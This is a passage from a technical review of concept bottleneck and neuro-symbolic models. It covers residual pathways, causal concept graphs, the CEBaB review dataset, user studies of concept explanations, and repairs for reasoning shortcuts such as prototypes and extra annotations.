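| AwA2, 9 concepts | 68.4% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%. A linear classifier that received only the true concepts reached 84.9%, so the residual contributed useful information even after correction. The extra loss term was important for large residuals. Without it, correcting concepts hardly changed label accuracy when the residual had 500 variables.

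On both versions of AwA2, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse overall, apparently because the learned correlations were misleading for some images. Further corrections improved the predictions. Marcou and colleagues also warn that a concept and a residual variable can vary together across images but have little covariance within any one image, in which case correcting the concept hardly changes the residual. The main experiments compare models with and without the extra loss term, but do not isolate the benefit of updating the residual. Nor can anyone check these updates against known causes, because the residual variables have no names, so nobody can say how one should change when, for example, a traffic light turns green.

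### Learning a causal graph

To handle both the traffic light and the tow truck, a model needs to represent which properties affect which others. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) arranges the concepts and labels in a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. A matrix holds a weight for every possible arrow. Training adjusts these weights so that each variable's causes predict it well. It also removes weak arrows and penalises loops. To compute $do(c = 0)$, the model deletes all arrows into $c$, sets $c$ to 0 and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

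If the graph has arrows from "red light" to both "stopped cars" and "stop", this procedure correctly shows that turning the light green changes the decision and removing the cars doesn't. But a graph with the first arrow reversed, from "stopped cars" to "red light", would fit the training data equally well, and it would wrongly imply that removing the cars turns the light green.

Dominici and colleagues set the initial weights using conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about one variable once another is known. For two concepts $a$ and $b$, the difference between the two directions is

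$$H(a \mid b) - H(b \mid a) = H(a) - H(b)$$

This depends only on how evenly each concept splits between "present" and "absent", which does not show which concept causes the other. For two concepts that always agree, the difference is zero. Training then changes the weights, but it favours sparse graphs that predict well, and a graph with a reversed arrow can predict just as well.

The researchers say that their graph shows how the model reasons and need not match the causes in the world. Their example is a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then heart attacks from smoking. It may predict well even though smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls such a model causally transparent but not causally reliable, and proposes learning the graph from background knowledge as well as data.

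On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the graph model predicted 78.2% of concepts and labels correctly, compared with 79.0% for a CBM. After people corrected seven groups of concepts, accuracy on the variables they had not corrected rose by about 15 percentage points. Dominici and colleagues also tested whether a user can stop one variable from influencing another by fixing the variables between them. Fixing them removed all of the effect in the graph model and almost none in a CBM. The graph model's result follows from its design, because fixing every variable that the first one directly affects leaves no path to the second.

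The main results measure how the model behaves, not whether the arrows in its graph match known causes. One arrow runs from "attractive" to "wearing lipstick", which is more plausible as a correlation in the photographs than as a cause. In a separate list of what-if answers, setting "wearing lipstick" to "yes" also switches on "attractive". In a graph without loops, changing an effect can't change its cause, so either the graph contained a loop or the examples came from different trained models.

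### Comparing with edited restaurant reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) provides a dataset of the paired inputs that such comparisons need. People rewrote each of 2,299 restaurant reviews as if a single aspect of the visit (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different. A writer might change "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" and keep the complaint about a rude waiter. Five people then judged each aspect of every text and gave the review one to five stars. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, and in 99% of the edits most judges agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

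The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to predict the star ratings, using only one text from each set of related versions so that it could not learn from the pairs. They then measured how much its prediction changed when an aspect went from negative to positive, which can be compared with the change in people's ratings:

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 stars | +1.90 |
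| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. Both sets rank the aspects in the same order, but BERT's effect is 45% too large for service and 37% too large for ambiance. Someone using the model to choose between improving service and improving food would overestimate the benefit of better service. Part of the difference may arise because the human figures cover the entire collection, including the training texts.

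The main experiment tested methods that estimate a concept's effect on an existing model. One, TCAV, finds a direction for the concept in the model's internal representation and measures how sensitive the output is to it. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), the TCAV score captures only an association between concept and prediction. Another method trains a simple predictor of BERT's output from the four aspects, then changes one aspect, much as one would with the label predictor of a CBM.

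A simple baseline beat almost all of these methods. To estimate the effect of bad food, it looked for a different real review that described bad food but had the same predicted values for the other aspects, and compared BERT's outputs for the two reviews. Only two other methods, one of them the simple predictor, matched the best result on any of the three error measures.

The pairs would also suit concept bottleneck models, which these experiments did not include. For food alone, 898 pairs have one negative and one positive version. A builder could change the "food" concept inside the model, run the model on both versions, and compare the two effects with the change in people's ratings.

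The writers kept everything else the same, so the pairs test each aspect's direct effect but not its effect on other aspects. Testing an arrow from "red light" to "stopped cars" requires different evidence, such as video of a junction where the lights run on a fixed timer. Cars can't influence the timer, so if they regularly stop just after the light turns red, the arrow points the right way.

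## Judging the explanations people receive

Developers can check a model's concepts with annotated samples and edited inputs. A passenger or patient usually gets only a short list of concepts shown next to the label as an explanation, and has to decide from that whether to trust the prediction.

### Three conclusions a reader will draw

Suppose a CBM for knee X-rays computes a score for "severe arthritis", with a weight of 2 for a narrow joint space and 1 for bone spurs. If it gives these concepts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, they add 1.8 and 0.8 to the score, and the screen shows "severe: narrow joint space 69%, bone spurs 31%". A reader will conclude that the knee has both properties, that the model used them, and that the joint space counted for more than twice as much as the spurs. Different faults make different conclusions false:

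| Fault | Explanation | What is wrong | Visible in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, with a lone pedestrian | "Stop: red light" | There is no red light | yes |
| Leaky "fur" concept | "Class A: fur" | The animal has fur, but so does class B; the exact value of 0.95 decided the label | no |
| Residual pathway | "Severe: narrow joint space 69%, bone spurs 31%" | An unnamed channel added another 3.9 to the score | no |
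| Red light inferred from brake lights | "Stop: red light" | The light is red, but the model used the brake lights | no |

With the residual pathway, the total score is 6.5, so the joint space accounts for 28% of it, the spurs for 12% and the unnamed channel for 60%.

Only Merge's error is visible to someone looking at the scene, but Merge's explanation is true whenever there is a red light, so a passenger could read dozens of true explanations before the first false one.

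A neuro-symbolic predictor that adds two digits might use the variables named for the left digit to represent the right one, and vice versa, and still get every sum right. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers and users are likely to expect the names to be accurate, because in ordinary logic programming a symbol's name matches its meaning by construction.

The display can also hide the scores behind each concept. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) showed users a blue box for each concept the model had detected and a grey box for each one it had not. The label predictor received a score between −1 and 1 for each concept, so a striped chest with a score of 0.1 looked the same to users as one with a score of 0.9.

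### What to show with an explanation

A reader who sees "red light" in an explanation needs to know how often that concept is right when the model outputs it. If 100 of 1,000 scenes have only a red light, 50 have only a pedestrian, 10 have both and 840 have neither, Merge outputs "red light" for 160 scenes and is right for 110 of them, or 69%.

Merge outputs "no pedestrian" in every scene, so it is right 94% of the time but never detects a pedestrian. In the 160 scenes where the car stops, it is right only 62.5% of the time. The display should therefore give the output's reliability in cases like the one being explained, along with the share of pedestrians that the model detects, which is zero here.

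Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez note that a concept bottleneck model's explanations can be unreliable even if its label probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that labels given a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Each concept therefore needs its own measure of uncertainty, for instance the disagreement among several concept extractors.

If a model has a residual pathway, the reader also needs to know how much of the decision came from unnamed information. This is easy to compute for the hybrid models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which add the residual's score for each class to the concepts' score. If the concepts put "melanoma" 0.4 ahead of the next diagnosis and the residual adds another 1.6, the residual accounts for 80% of the lead. If the concepts favour the other diagnosis, the explanation should show this too.

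Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly changed wrong predictions and left confident ones alone, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, so it must have changed the label on at least 16% of the photographs. A list of concepts would not explain those labels, because the concepts alone favoured a different class.

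Some models combine the two channels in a way that prevents this split. For these models, a builder can replace the residual with one from a randomly chosen image and report how often the label changes. Leakage measures serve a similar purpose for information hidden in the concept values.

### Early studies

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that explanations can depend heavily on the images used to produce them. They explained a scene classifier twice with the same method, taking the concept annotations from a different image collection each time. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. Since both lists were for the same classifier, at least one described it poorly. Post-hoc CBMs can also learn their concepts from a separate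 image collection, which may affect their explanations in the same way.

They also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. "Bathroom", for example, came with the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't depend on detecting the toilet first. The comparison favours the classes, though, because a whole network was trained on the scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of a ready-made image representation.

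In a study with 125 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, participants marked which listed concepts they saw in each of ten images. The researchers used these answers to compute which of four classes the explanation would favour. Another group saw example images of each class instead of concepts and guessed the model's prediction.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Agreement with the model's class |
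|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Even with eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those present, so they would be unreliable judges of a model's concept list. When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64, whereas the usual CUB models have 112.

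Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people can use concepts to improve a whole model. Participants saw which concepts mattered for a class and removed those that seemed irrelevant. For example, if a model has learned to associate beds with dogs, a person can delete "dog" from the concepts for "bed". In 270 runs, 30 people removed an average of 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds. Their edits improved accuracy about half as much as fine-tuning, which retrains the model on new data, and about 80% as much as an automatic procedure that removes the most harmful concepts one by one.

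That is a good result for half a minute's work. But people chose which concepts to delete by their names, and the study measured the effect on labels. It did not test whether people would notice that a concept called "dog" responded to carpets.

### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. They saw the predictions of a CBM that was right on 70% of the images as a second opinion, and they could adjust its concepts.

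Participants agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they left the concepts alone. When they adjusted a concept, they had agreed with the model's original label only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that people who didn't adjust concepts trusted the model too much, and that adjusting them brought trust closer to the model's real accuracy. Another explanation is that people adjusted concepts on images where they already disagreed with the label. The model may also have been more than 70% accurate on the images they left alone.

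The second study had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a CBM. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. Half of the participants had an accurate model. The other half had one trained on cards with differently designed aces and sevens, so it made more mistakes on ordinary cards. The table gives the average share of best moves for each group, leaving out people who also saw maps of the important parts of the image:

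| | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could adjust concepts but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Adjusted concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts improved play, although the evidence is modest (one-tailed p = 0.042, with 13 people in each original group). Among players who could adjust the inaccurate model's concepts, those who did played better than those who didn't. However, players chose whether to adjust the concepts, and the difference across both models was not statistically significant.

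The players noticed some wrong concepts. Over time they made fewer adjustments where the model had read the cards correctly, but continued to make about two per move where it had misread them. Only 23 of the 52 people who could adjust concepts ever did. The players could also see the cards, so a wrong total was much easier to spot than a misjudged skin feature would be.

### How often people correct a wrong concept

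Bogani and colleagues ran two much larger studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person saw ten items, and the model's label was wrong for two of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone, with the model's label, with the label and six concepts, or with concepts they could also change.

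| People's accuracy | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people without help, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the label.

People who could change concepts changed wrong ones more often than right ones. With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. With sparrows, where the concepts were visible features such as a white throat, they changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They therefore recognised some errors, but left at least two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged. About a third of these participants never changed anything.

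Even a low rate of changes to right concepts matters, because most concepts are right. A person who sees ten birds with six concepts each sees 60 concept values. If one in ten is wrong, the sparrow rates imply changes to 2.0 of the 6 wrong values and 2.7 of the 54 right ones, which would leave the model with slightly more errors than before. (Some of these changes may have been experiments to see how the label would respond.)

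Sparrow accuracy was higher when people changed at least one concept (88%) than when they changed none (79%). Without the people who never changed a concept, that group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than that of the group that saw only labels. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion may have left a more motivated group. They doubt that motivation explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But motivation could matter more for sparrows, where people can settle whether a concept is right by looking carefully at the picture.

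### Do wrong concepts change people's trust?

The questionnaires showed no significant difference in overall trust between people who saw concepts and people who saw only labels. People who had changed concepts gave lower ratings to one of the eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice.

Bogani and colleagues also tested whether wrong concepts made people reject the model's label on sparrow images it had labelled correctly. When people could see but not change the concepts, each wrong concept multiplied their odds of giving the right answer by an estimated 0.72. If 90% would otherwise have been right, one wrong concept would reduce this to about 87%. When people could change the concepts, the estimated multiplier was 1.21. The two estimates differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither differed significantly from 1 (no effect). This is only a hint that wrong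 concepts undermine trust in right labels.

The researchers did not control how many concepts were wrong, so harder images may have caused both the concept errors and the wrong answers. A direct test would show everyone the same images and labels, but randomly give some people the right concepts and others plausible wrong ones. No study found so far does this for concept-based models, so it remains unknown whether convincing but wrong concepts make people trust a model more.

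*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied explanations of language models' answers, with 25 people for each type of explanation. It defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those that people judge to be right. False trust was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. A concept-based model could likewise list the concepts that count against its label, but this would need to be tested separately.

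Results from online volunteers may also not carry over to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, and four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field. The survey suggests many participants in the other studies had little incentive to check the recommendations.

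### When imperfect concepts help

A wrong explanation can arguably still be useful. If a model labels an email fraudulent because of "time pressure" but the email mentions no deadline, the reader has a reason to doubt the label.

The email study supports this. When the model's label was wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. These figures and the overall accuracies can be used to estimate false trust, the share of accepted labels that were wrong. It was about 11% when people saw only labels and about 8% when they also saw concepts. The sparrow study found no significant benefit of this kind, and the improvement over working alone was significant only when the model's label was right.

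Imperfect concepts help people most when concept errors and label errors occur together, because anyone who spots a mistake in the explanation then has reason to doubt the label. With a reasoning shortcut, the model reaches correct labels through wrong concepts, so a passenger who notices Merge's false "red light" may reject a correct decision to stop. With leakage, the label may be wrong even when every displayed concept is right.

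### Proofs about concept variables

Engineers may want a mathematical proof that the system is safe, instead of an explanation for each decision. Marconato and colleagues give the example of verifying that a vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. They warn that such a proof is only as trustworthy as the concept "pedestrian".

For the ambulance's emergency rule (stop only for pedestrians), a verifier checks both combinations of concept values in which "pedestrian" is 1, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The rule gives "stop" for both, so the proof succeeds, even though the ambulance never stops with Merge.

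With $c_{\text{ped}}$ for the true value and $\hat c_{\text{ped}}$ for the predicted one, the proof establishes

$$\hat c_{\text{ped}} = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{stop}$$

while safety requires

$$c_{\text{ped}} = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{stop}$$

Including the neural network in the proof still doesn't show that the extractor detects every real pedestrian. Nobody can prove this from the rule, because the rule doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Merge would pass even if a verifier could check every possible image, because no image makes it report a pedestrian.

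An annotated sample can at least limit how often the proof fails to protect someone. If the rule always stops for a reported pedestrian, the ambulance can drive on only when the extractor misses one:

$$P(\text{go} \mid \text{pedestrian}) \;\le\; P(\hat c_{\text{ped}} = 0 \mid \text{pedestrian})$$

If an extractor misses 2% of pedestrians, the ambulance fails to stop in at most 2% of scenes with pedestrians. For Merge the limit is 100%, so the proof guarantees nothing. If an extractor misses none in a random sample of 300 scenes with pedestrians, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. This holds only for scenes like those in the sample, so a test on daytime images would not support the same claim about night scenes.

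## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

An annotated sample can reveal that an extractor misses pedestrians, but curing the fault takes a change to the training. Shortcuts depend on the rule, the training data, the objective and the class of learnable extractors, and a repair has to change at least one of these. The driving task is small enough to work out in advance what each change would achieve. Under the old rule, with all four kinds of scene in the data, 27 maps fit the labels:

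| Repair | What it changes | What it costs | Maps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 27 |
| Read the light and the road from separate image regions | learnable extractors | a reliable way to split the image | 1 |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | objective | a second network | 6 |
| Train on the emergency rule as well | rule | a second label for every scene | 4 |
| Emergency rule and reconstruction | rule, objective | both of the above | 2 |
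| Emergency rule, and concept annotations for the two kinds of scene with a pedestrian | rule, objective | second labels and some annotation | 1 |
| Old rule only, and concept annotations for the three kinds of scene with a hazard | objective | more annotation | 1 |

The four maps that fit both rules differ only in the value they give the red light in the two kinds of scene with a pedestrian, so annotating those scenes leaves only the correct map. Without the emergency rule, the same annotations would leave three maps, because the extractor could still map a lone red light to any of the three "stop" combinations.

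### Splitting the image or tightening the rule

Giving each concept its own image region removes all 26 shortcuts without any annotation, so this is the repair to consider first. It works only if each region contains evidence for that concept alone. If the crop around the traffic light also shows people on the crossing below, the network can again learn to report them as red lights. Marconato and colleagues note that driving datasets seldom include boxes around objects, so this repair has to rely on an object detector, whose mistakes then affect training. Separating the regions also isn't enough when the rule is vague, such as one based on the parity of a sum.

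Another repair that needs no annotations is to add facts to the rule. Marconato and colleagues suggest stating that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. In the version of the driving task where "go" also requires a green light, six combinations of the three concepts can occur on the road, and five of them mean "stop". Without the new fact, an extractor can report each of those five as any of seven "stop" combinations, including two with a light that is both red and green, so $7^5 = 16{,}807$ maps fit the rule. Ruling out the impossible reports leaves $5^5 = 3{,}125$. This removes about four fifths of the maps, but far too many remain. Some rules can't be tightened at all. Adding a constraint to the rule of addition, for example, would change what addition means.

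Adding a second task is another way to tighten the rule, because the concepts then have to satisfy both rules at once. How much this helps depends on the pair of tasks. With only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 as training data, 60 ways of reading the digits fit. If each pair also has a label for whether the first digit is larger, 15 remain. If the second label is the product instead, four remain, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the digits, so a model can swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, and still get both labels right. Marconato and colleagues recommend the product as a better second label, but their claim that it leaves only the correct reading isn't quite right. Using the sum, product and comparison together does leave only the correct reading.

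The second labels can be as expensive as concept annotations. In the driving example, the two are identical, because an ambulance stops exactly when there is a pedestrian. The repair saves money when the second labels already exist, for instance in recordings of ambulance drivers.

### Training terms that need no annotation

Three popular repairs add a term to the training loss and use only the images themselves.

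Reconstruction penalises merged concepts by training a second network, a decoder, to redraw the image from the concepts. It assumes that the concepts correspond to distinct visual features, which is reasonable for handwritten digits. But a decoder can't redraw a street scene if it is only told that a pedestrian is present. According to Marconato and colleagues, real dashcam images would need extra information such as object outlines, which makes the method impractical for them.

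Entropy maximisation is much cheaper. It averages the concept predictions over a batch of images and rewards the model for spreading that average over all concept combinations:

$$\text{maximise}\quad H\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(c \mid x_i)\Big)$$

Merge scores badly because it never uses two of the four combinations. But the term assumes that the true concepts are spread evenly, and on the road they aren't. Of 160 scenes where the car must stop, perhaps 100 have only a red light, 50 only a pedestrian and 10 both. An extractor that reports each of these three combinations about 53 times has higher entropy than a correct one, so a large weight on this term would introduce errors.

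Contrastive learning trains the model to give the same concepts to two altered versions of one image, such as a digit shifted or slightly rotated, and different concepts to different images. The alterations must preserve the image's meaning, which rules out a half-turn that would change a 6 into a 9. The method also tends to give different concepts to two photographs of the same kind of scene, because there are no annotations to show that they match.

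All three act against collapse, but none can detect Swap.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested these terms on the parity of a sum of two digits, with a CBM and with the probabilistic variant of Deep Symbolic Learning. Reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning didn't improve the concepts or the learned label predictor, either individually or all together. Contrastive learning did reduce collapse, the only clear gain, but as with the self-explaining network, this didn't lead to better concepts. Results on the rendered Clevr scenes were similar.

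Adding concept annotations did improve every measure. The question is then how few annotations are enough.

### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use each annotated image as a fixed point of comparison. Their network turns an image into a vector $z$. The average vector of the annotated examples of concept value $c$ is its prototype $\mu_c$, and the model predicts the value whose prototype is closest:

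$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2}}$$

If an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the prototype for "9", and is far from all the others, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.88. The usual label loss still trains the network, but the network can no longer assign digits to images arbitrarily. To classify every 4 as a 9, it would have to place images of 4 closer to the annotated 9 than to the annotated 4.

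The method assumes that images with the same concept value form a cluster, separate from those of other values. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that, under this assumption, annotating one image per value leaves no more shortcuts than annotating every image in which that value occurs.

The experiments compared a version of DeepProbLog that uses prototypes with two alternatives. One was the same system without concept annotations, and the other was a version whose network was first trained on the annotated images in the ordinary way. In the first two tasks, this pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies of the images. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the system must add two even or two odd digits, and in Kand-Logic it must decide whether coloured shapes form a pattern.

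| Concept F1 of DeepProbLog | No annotations | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, one image per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic, one image per concept class | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA, 126 images | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the digits, the prototypes made a large difference. On the coloured shapes, nearly all of the gain came from having annotations at all. On real driving images, an F1 of 0.16 is still very poor, and the improvement is about as large as the variation between runs. Streets probably violate the cluster assumption, because two scenes with a pedestrian may have little else in common. (Bortolotti and colleagues measured 0.44 for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, so only comparisons within each paper are safe.)

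Leaving one Kand-Logic concept without any annotated examples lowered DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two without any lowered it to 0.42.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried older repairs on MNIST-EvenOdd, alone and together. The table gives concept F1 for DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, and Semantic Loss, which penalises a network for assigning probability to combinations that break the rule.

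| Repair | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Annotating all images of 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy maximisation and annotations | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The third row is surprising because these annotations should be enough. Given the digit 4, the sums 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 determine 6 and 8, which then determine 0 and 2. The digit 9 does the same for the other odd digits. Only the correct reading fits, yet DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.01. A model that recognised just the two annotated digits could score about 0.2, so DeepProbLog hadn't even learned those. The optimisation failed, and counting shortcuts doesn't detect that kind of failure. Adding the entropy term, which by itself did nothing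 for DeepProbLog, apparently helped training escape a bad starting point.

In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's results, two of the older repairs, the entropy term and the annotations, were enough to match prototypes for two of the three systems. They nevertheless conclude that matching prototypes requires combining all three older repairs.

### Prototypes without a special loss

Prototype models still need someone to write a differentiable version of the rule for each task. Soft-PNet (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*) replaces the differentiable rule with a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy the rule. It picks combinations that give the right label, weights each by how well it matches the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average.

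Suppose an image of a 4 and an image of a 6 are labelled with their sum, 10. The prototypes give the first image a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "9", and the second 0.5 for "6" and 0.2 for "1". The candidate (4, 6) then scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and (9, 1) scores $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$. If the other candidates score close to zero, the rule raises the probability of "4" for the first image from 0.6, already a fairly good guess, to a target of $0.30/0.36 = 0.83$.

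With one annotated image per concept, plus altered copies of it, concept accuracy was as follows:

| | No prototypes | Prototypes with Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 27.3% | 85.4% | 96.4% |
| Sudoku boards of handwritten digits | 31.8% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| Kand-Logic | not tested | 91.5% | 90.3% |

Soft-PNet's advantage on MNIST-EvenOdd is mostly reliability. The older prototype method's results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 17 points), which Galván-López and colleagues attribute to runs that ended in a shortcut. Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same combination of prototypes and Semantic Loss, so the gap may also reflect differences in set-up. On the other two tasks, the methods were about equally accurate, but Soft-PNet trained faster, taking half as long per pass through the sudoku data.

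The researchers also removed parts of Soft-PNet on the sudoku task. Digit accuracy fell to 73% when the model kept only one candidate per board, compared with 90% without prototypes, although the researchers call the loss of the prototypes the most damaging. If the stored list doesn't represent the possible combinations well, the true combination may never be among the candidates.

### Annotating everything, and pairs missing from training

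Full concept supervision is the most direct repair, but it usually takes the most work. Marconato and colleagues note that in the worst case it requires annotations for every combination of concepts, because a flexible extractor can fit the annotated combinations and get the others wrong. The 21 driving concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Processing objects separately reduces the number of annotations needed, since what the network learns about a pedestrian in one scene carries over to the next. Labels from a foundation model take less work to obtain but introduce errors of their own. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, none of the methods tried on BDD-OIA (concept supervision, prototypes, entropy maximisation and training on concept values inferred from the labels) prevented every shortcut.

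If the label predictor is learned, even perfect concepts do not guarantee correct labels. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on the parity task without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on only those pairs. "Label predictor supervised" means that the label predictor also trained on true concept values with their labels.

| Concepts supervised | Label predictor supervised | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, unseen pairs |
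|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, and is what the shortcut of subtracting one parity from the other would produce. Annotating all the concepts removed that shortcut but did not constrain how the label predictor handled unseen pairs. The labels were good only when both the concepts and the label predictor were supervised.

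The training pairs don't determine these answers, so the method in the last row must have succeeded either because extra examples covered the unseen pairs or because the network happened to generalise well. However, when the label predictor received the true digits of the unseen pairs instead of its own extractor's output, its F1 averaged only 0.69 and varied greatly between runs. Reusing this label predictor with a better extractor could therefore give worse labels. Replacing it with a hand-written rule avoids this problem.

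### Changing how the logic works

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, look for a remedy in the reasoning itself. They write the rules as a matrix, with one row per rule, and give every statement the network can make a truth value between 0 and 1. A rule with $n$ conditions of truth values $w_1, \dots, w_n$ applies to the degree

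$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i - (n-1)\Big)$$

so two conditions at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. Training penalises the network for each violated rule, and the error flows directly to the statements responsible.

In one test, researchers hid all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything, by never calling a rotated image a 9. DeepProbLog and three other systems learned nothing about the digit and recognised 0% of the sixes. The matrix method recognised 92.3%, but an existing system, DeepStochLog, reached 97.7%. When the researchers hid the labels for 9 instead, the matrix method fell to 65.6%, while DeepStochLog reached 96.2%.

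Two conditions at 0.5 give a penalty of 0, even though the network half violates the rule. The formula therefore doesn't support Takemura and Inoue's explanation of their result, which is that the matrix forces each statement to be nearly true or nearly false.

Their other test adds training sums to MNIST-Half, which starts with 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They ran NeurASP, another neuro-symbolic system, both with the ordinary rule of addition and with a list of the permitted digit pairs. The scores are the share of digits read correctly:

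| Added sums | Readings that fit | Matrix method | NeurASP, listed pairs | NeurASP, addition | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 68.3% | 97.4% | 41.1% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 1 | 80.1% | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 1 | 81.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.2% |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 0 + 4 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the test digits are 0 or 1, so the first row is the score of a model that reads those two correctly and takes a shortcut for the rest. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 to the training data rules out both shortcuts, because it fixes the digit 2 and therefore 3 and 4. Yet the matrix method needed two more sums before it read nearly every digit correctly, so here too, ruling out every shortcut wasn't enough for training to succeed.

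Better data helped these models more than the new logic did. With two extra sums, NeurASP matched or beat the matrix method, apart from shortfalls of a fraction of a point in the last row. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is little evidence about shortcuts, since any model that had learned 0 + 0 = 0 would at least recognise the zeros. DeepProbLog must have failed to fit the training labels in this set-up. All of these tests used handwritten digits, so there is no evidence yet that the matrix method helps with photographs.

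### Letting the model's doubt direct the annotation

When some shortcuts remain, a model can still assign low confidence to the concepts they affect. But Marconato and colleagues describe ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors as very confident even about concepts with the wrong meaning.

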